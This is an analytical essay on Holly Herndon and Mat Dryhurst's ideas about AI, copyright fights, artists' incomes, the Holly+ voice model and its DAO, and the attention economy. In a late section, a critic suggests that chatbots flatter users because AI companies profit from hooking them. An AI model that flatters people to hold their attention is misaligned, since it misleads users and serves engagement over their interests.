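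### The quarrel over copyright

Many campaigns by artists call for courts and governments to make AI companies license what they train on. Herndon has complained that copyright can lock out small organisations. Dryhurst made the point more sharply in his interview with Meier, where he said that many people who worry about authoritarian AI are "ideologically committed" to copyright rules that would leave only a handful of companies able to build AI. He called that a contradiction.

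Some evidence supports this. Researchers at the Data Provenance Initiative, whose work Open Future summarises, warned that new restrictions on web data would harm small companies and research projects most, because they can't pay for licences.

The campaigners argue that copyright is the only control artists already have that a court will enforce. It also gives artists something to sell, since a company has little reason to pay for work it can lawfully take. A registry that depends on goodwill gives them neither, and a public-domain dataset pays living artists nothing.

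The couple's own dataset also weakens their argument. Under strict copyright, a small developer could still train on its 12.4 million free images, which might become more valuable if larger scraped collections were no longer available. The developer's model would still be worse than that of a company that could license everything, so Dryhurst's worry remains. But that worry is about how good open models would be, and "only a handful of companies able to train" is too strong.

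### Steyerl's objection

In a section of her book *Medium Hot* called "'Creativity' as Pretext", Hito Steyerl argues that AI art distracts from worse uses of the technology. Her criticism goes beyond training data, and the book also covers carbon emissions and the displacement of workers. If she is right, artists could win every argument about consent and still have no say over what matters most, while their exhibitions made the technology look friendlier.

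Dryhurst partly agrees with her. He told Meier that the most legitimate criticism of AI is that it concentrates power, even if the people at the leading companies mean well. He wants better-informed governments and support for open models, and he complained about politicians who don't know what a transformer is (the design behind most current language models). A choir in a gallery does little to inform governments or support open models, although it may teach visitors something. Steyerl's charge fits the couple's exhibitions better than it fits Spawning, which tried to change how the industry behaves. She said "someone's got to try" when discussing the couple's attempts at solutions with The Atlantic, so she seems to see the difference.

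### What refusal has won

Artists and publishers who opposed the companies have had mixed results, but they have won some things that Spawning could not.

The simplest form of refusal is to block the programs that collect data. Websites began doing this in large numbers in the autumn of 2023, after OpenAI and Google explained how. Within a year, according to the Data Provenance Initiative, more than 28% of the most important sources in one widely used training dataset were completely off limits. But blocking is only a request, which the programs can ignore, and it mostly helps people who run their own websites.

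In 2024, France's competition authority fined Google €250 million, partly because it had used news publishers' work to train its chatbot without telling them. Until September 2023, publishers could keep their articles out of the chatbot only by also removing them from Google's search results. The fine enforced commitments Google had made in an earlier settlement with the publishers, so it resulted from negotiation backed by law.

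In late 2024 the UK government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner had reserved their rights, much like the system Spawning had built its tools for. British artists, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, campaigned against the proposal, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. The campaign held off the change but gave artists no new rights or money.

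Lawsuits have won money for record companies. Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest, sued Suno and Udio in 2024 for copying their recordings. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies a month later. The settlements came with licences for new services, and Warner said its artists would decide whether the services could use their voices and songs. This is close to the opt-in standard Herndon has argued for, and the labels got it by suing. The companies did not publish the sums, so it is hard to tell how much will reach individual musicians.

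Authors got a clearer result in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors won compensation for the piracy but no right to refuse training.

These cases count against Herndon's claim that refusal hands the decisions to others, at least when the people refusing can go to court. They also give her some support, because the labels eventually made deals. The labels could bargain because they owned huge catalogues and could afford to sue. Spawning tried to bargain without either advantage. Musicians who release their own records are in much the same position, and they had no say in the terms Warner and Universal agreed.

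## How she thinks artists can still earn a living

Musicians who can't sue an AI company and have no catalogue to license still need to earn a living. Herndon has been fairly calm about their prospects since November 2019, when two other singers argued about the subject on Twitter. Grimes had said on a podcast that live music would soon be obsolete, and that an AI with general intelligence could bring about "the end of art, human art". Fact (2019) reported that Zola Jesus replied by calling her "the voice of silicon fascist privilege".

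Herndon posted a statement addressed to Grimes and Zola Jesus. The Line of Best Fit's *Holly Herndon adds her thoughts to Grimes and Zola Jesus' discussion* quotes her as writing, "AI most likely won't replace musicians outright." She argued that drum machines "made basic drumming accessible to musicians but didn't replace *great* drummers", and that AI tools would likewise give producers more to work with. She was more worried about unaccountable multinational companies teaching people to understand culture the way a machine does.

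### Whether the drum-machine comparison still holds

In 2019 Spawn could get stuck on a vowel, but today anyone can type a sentence into Suno and get a finished song that most listeners can't tell from a human one. Herndon anticipated some of this in her statement, where she acknowledged that AI might produce generic music by itself. But comparing AI to a drum machine now understates what the software can replace. A drum machine supplies one part, and somebody still has to program it and write the rest of the song, while Suno does the work of the drummer, singer, songwriter and producer.

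Her forecast was more modest than the comparison, and it has held up so far. Fully AI-generated tracks get only 1–3% of streams on Deezer. Even if the service paid for every play, they would take about the same share of royalties, a small but real loss to musicians.

The comparison also concedes that drummers who were merely good may have lost work. Crooked Timber's *A note on the threat to art from AI* (2026) uses a similar distinction from Marx, between Milton, who wrote *Paradise Lost* because it was in his nature, and "the literary proletarian of Leipzig", who produced compendia on political economy. AI can produce the compendia, but one person often does both kinds of work. A drummer who hopes to become great may first play weddings and advertising jingles for years, and may still need the jingles afterwards.

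### Commissions so far

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, measured demand for this sort of everyday work using more than a million job posts from a large freelancing platform, dating from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared the kinds of work that AI could do with kinds that still needed a lot of manual effort, before and after the new tools came out. This helps to separate the effect of AI from anything that affected the whole platform, such as a slump in hiring.

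Job posts for image work fell by 17%, relative to the manual jobs, after image generators arrived. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21% in the eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and paid better. The last finding gives Herndon some support, because it suggests that highly skilled people kept the better work. But the data cover job posts rather than incomes, and they stop in mid-2023, when the tools were far weaker than they are now.

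Surveys come closer to measuring income, though they rely on self-reports. Lovato and colleagues surveyed 459 artists for *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024) and found that most were worried about AI's effect on the art workforce. For *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025), Collett asked 258 published novelists in Britain about losses that had already happened. AI had reduced their income, 39% said, in some cases because they had lost the other work that paid for their writing. People with a grievance are probably more likely to answer such a survey, and novelists can't always know why a client stopped hiring them. Still, the result is what one would expect if commercial work, such as playing on jingles, pays for great drumming.

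Musicians' losses are harder to see. When a company generates its own background music for an advert instead of hiring a composer, Deezer's figures don't include the lost work.

### Live shows and reputation

Herndon's first answer is live performance. In January 2026 posts, she called it a separate economy from streaming and added that "Arguably performance becomes even more important." Dryhurst often makes the related argument that people still want a human DJ, even though software has long been able to do the job. Even Grimes backed down on this in 2019, saying there was "no question" that a live human performer is among the most moving things people can experience, according to Exclaim!

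The DJ example works well for jobs done in front of an audience, but composers of hold music and illustrators don't perform for one.

Herndon also used to describe dependence on live shows as a problem. She told Sosnovskaya (2021), in *Holly Herndon for One for All*, that musicians are "used to not being valued for our records", so they have to put all their energy into the live show and the recordings suffer. A month earlier, she told Darville in *Holly Herndon on the power of machine learning* that COVID "decimated most musicians' livelihoods for at least a year". If AI reduces what recordings earn, more musicians will depend on live shows, which shut down completely in 2020. She may well be right that performance will hold its value, but by her earlier account it's a poor substitute for being paid for records.

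Her second answer is reputation, which she expects listeners to use as a filter when there is too much to listen to. She gave the example of an expert who uses AI to write an article they wouldn't otherwise have time to write. She thinks it will have at least as much substance as an article written by hand by a non-expert with more time. Readers who know the expert's record can trust the article without asking how it was made.

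This is plausible, but newcomers have no such record. The couple's remedy seems to be the scene, a small community where people get to know each other's work. Herndon told CoinDesk in *‘How Can Information Be Free but Expensive?’* (2022) that she and Dryhurst come from "deep scenes" where a newcomer spends time learning who the elders are and which arguments have already happened. In the same interview, Dryhurst complained that streaming had promised musicians they no longer needed a label, and that the rewards then collected "at the top". He wanted many competing institutions to replace what was lost but admitted that the funding for them had mostly disappeared, so for now a reputation filter could easily concentrate money in the way he dislikes.

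### Working one level upstream

Dryhurst makes the most ambitious economic claim. He told Meier that once people have "infinity machines", the skill of producing any single image or song "loses much of its value". He finds it more interesting to work "one level upstream", on the models, datasets and permission systems behind images and songs. Herndon also practises this protocol art, but the claim that ordinary craft is losing its value is Dryhurst's.

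He supports it mainly by pointing to the influence of platform designers. In ArtReview's *What Is Post-AI Art?* he thought it would be hard to argue that traditional artists had made the most consequential creative decisions of the past 15 years. But platform designers get salaries from companies that sell advertising or software, and an artist who designs a good set of rules has no such employer. The couple gave away the image dataset they built through Spawning, so they didn't earn money from other people's use of it.

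Their best-known sale, at Christie's, was a print, the kind of single image that ought to be losing value. Dryhurst would probably reply that the buyer paid for the system behind it. He says the artist Trevor Paglen's photographs are beautiful but are really about the research and systems behind them. Collectors may think this way too, in which case protocol art earns money as conceptual art already did, from a small number of buyers who care about context. One set of rules can also serve thousands of people, which suggests that the world needs far fewer rule designers than it has illustrators.

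### How Holly+ shares money

The couple's most detailed attempt to turn this into an income is Holly+, a model of Herndon's voice that she put online in July 2021. The developers Never Before Heard Sounds built it from isolated recordings of her singing that she gave them. Users upload audio, even a full track with several instruments, and get back a version that sounds as if Herndon were singing it. The first version of the model sounded scratchy. A later one works in real time. When Dryhurst first tested it, Herndon heard her voice with a British accent and had to leave the room.

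Anyone can use the public Holly+ tool without asking. Herndon told Darville that a user could publish the result anywhere and that it was "100% yours", so a musician who puts a Holly+ track on Spotify owes her nothing. She said this was easier to allow because the voice was so rough, and that a more natural likeness would raise new questions.

Only works that carry her official endorsement need approval. To approve them, she set up a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group that uses a blockchain to manage shared money and vote on decisions. Its first members were Herndon, Dryhurst, her management team and the two developers. Artists can submit works, and those the DAO accepts go on sale as NFTs, blockchain tokens that record who owns a digital item. Buyers can check that a work is official, and if someone makes an offensive recording in her voice, she can point out that the DAO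 did not approve it.

The auction page for Holly+ sets out the split. The artist who made the work gets 50% of the profit, the DAO's treasury gets 40% to pay for new tools, and Herndon gets 10% for the use of her likeness. When the buyer resells the work, 10% of the price comes back as a royalty, which the same three parties divide in the same proportions. Suppose a work makes a profit of $1,000 and the buyer later resells it for $5,000, which produces a royalty of $500:

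| | First sale | Resale royalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing artist (50%) | $500 | $250 | $750 |
| DAO treasury (40%) | $400 | $200 | $600 |
| Herndon (10%) | $100 | $50 | $150 |

Dryhurst gave a different figure in 2024, when he told Art Basel that the system would share profits from any media made with Herndon's voice "50-50 back to Holly". That is correct only if the treasury's share is counted as hers. Her personal share was a tenth, and it came only from works sold through the gallery. Grimes did ask for half the proceeds when she invited people to make AI songs with her voice in April 2023, as Prakash (2023) reported in *‘Feel free’*.

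Holly+'s earnings do not seem to be public. STARTS Prize's *Holly+*, the citation for an award the project won in 2022, mentions 70 works sold and hundreds of people with a vote, but gives no sums. To make $50,000 from 70 works at 10%, Herndon would have needed each to bring in about $7,100 in profit. She said that the gallery wasn't about financial gain, and she may have been content with much less.

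DAOs have lost some of their appeal since then. Fortune (2026) reports that a few large holders often decide the votes and that investors and founders have soured on the idea. Dryhurst is more positive about NFTs. He told Meier that the only art studios he knows that are growing are involved in NFTs, though he is describing his own circle.

Holly+ shows that an artist can let people copy her voice and still sell something. Herndon thinks unofficial versions can make the official ones more valuable, much as a widely shared picture can make the original more desirable. That works only if people care whether Herndon approved a recording. Few people would pay extra for the approval of a session singer they have never heard of.

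### The attention economy

Herndon also told Herman that many criticisms of generative AI are really criticisms of the present internet and of how badly creative work does in an attention economy, where platforms earn money by holding users' attention. Dryhurst defines slop, the usual insult for low-quality AI content, as "the media that attention networks prompt humans to make". He told Meier that making it doesn't require AI because "You can do it with your fingers."

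This is a fair diagnosis, since musicians were complaining about streaming royalties and the pressure to post constantly long before Suno existed. It is less reassuring about the future, because musicians who were already badly paid can still lose the income they have left.

Dryhurst goes further and thinks AI could loosen the attention economy's hold. As he and Herndon explained it to The Atlantic, the argument goes roughly like this:

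1. AI can now imitate influencers, people who post to provoke anger, and formulaic pop stars.
2. So much of this material will appear that the people who make it most cynically will lose their influence.
3. People will turn to AI systems that they ask for what they want, in place of feeds that choose for them. Dryhurst calls this an "intention economy".
4. With better tools and less scrolling, what friends make together could come to matter more than what celebrities sell.

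Herndon adds that AI agents could sort through the rubbish online and leave people free to meet in person. Dryhurst cites the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models as evidence that chatbots needn't behave like social media. He summarises it as an instruction to the models not to waste people's time or keep them longer than necessary.

Spencer Kornhaber, who interviewed the couple for The Atlantic, was not persuaded. He wrote that chatbots probably wouldn't flatter people so much if the big AI companies had no interest in hooking users. Dryhurst accepts that the flattery is a problem but expects engineers to fix it. Herndon's own warning seems more accurate. In HOLO's *Generative AI Will Streamline, Not Diversify, Culture, Holly Herndon Warns* (2023), she said that automation "will amplify whatever it is pointed at", and that if engagement remains the goal, the result will be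 content avatars that perform 24 hours a day. The outcome therefore depends on how companies earn their money.

The third step also doesn't by itself provide anyone with an income. Someone who asks an AI for a song and gets exactly what they wanted has escaped the feed but hasn't paid a musician. The fourth step might be good for culture and still bad for professionals, since friends who make music for each other don't usually charge for it.

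### Who can follow her

Most of the income Herndon describes depends on advantages that a session singer or a jobbing illustrator doesn't have. She has museum commissions, a respected record label, a doctorate and recognition in the art world. Holly+ alone involved two technical partners, Never Before Heard Sounds in New York and Voctro Labs in Barcelona.

Herndon and Dryhurst know that artists' old sources of income are disappearing. Dryhurst told CoinDesk that they had booked a photo shoot at a famous Berlin studio because they couldn't afford to record there. When he said he was embarrassed, the man he was talking to replied that nobody could afford to record, and that the studio was booked for photo shoots five days a week. "There's no cavalry coming," Dryhurst said, and he concluded that artists have to stay close to the people who build new technology. Herndon said in the same interview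 that self-sustaining artists have always had to work out the business side too. Both remarks may be true, but they are advice to individuals, and the advice is easier to follow with connections like theirs.

Herndon and Dryhurst like to describe creation as collective, and Herndon told Scientific American that AI is throwing the model of the individual genius "on its head". Kornhaber worried that taking apart the idea of the author "could be a path to paying artists even less". A company that wants to avoid paying for training data would welcome the idea that nobody owns a style. The couple reply that for most of history artists were craftspeople with a role in daily life, who painted churches or played in taverns. Those artists were paid, but their patrons couldn't get the same work more cheaply from a machine.

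The collective view is also hard to reconcile with Herndon's faith in reputation, which belongs to a named person. Holly+ avoids the conflict because many people make the work while the official results carry her name.

One of Herndon's proposals could help artists who aren't famous. She told Art Basel that developers could train a general model on public-domain material and then refine it on smaller collections owned by individuals or groups, "who can earn from their contributions". A group of session singers could license a shared voice model, and buyers might want it for its sound even if they didn't know who the singers were. The singers' bargaining power would depend on how hard the sound was to get elsewhere. Dryhurst noted in the same interview that nobody can copyright a voice as such, and a company that needs a pleasant backing vocal has plenty of other voices to choose from.
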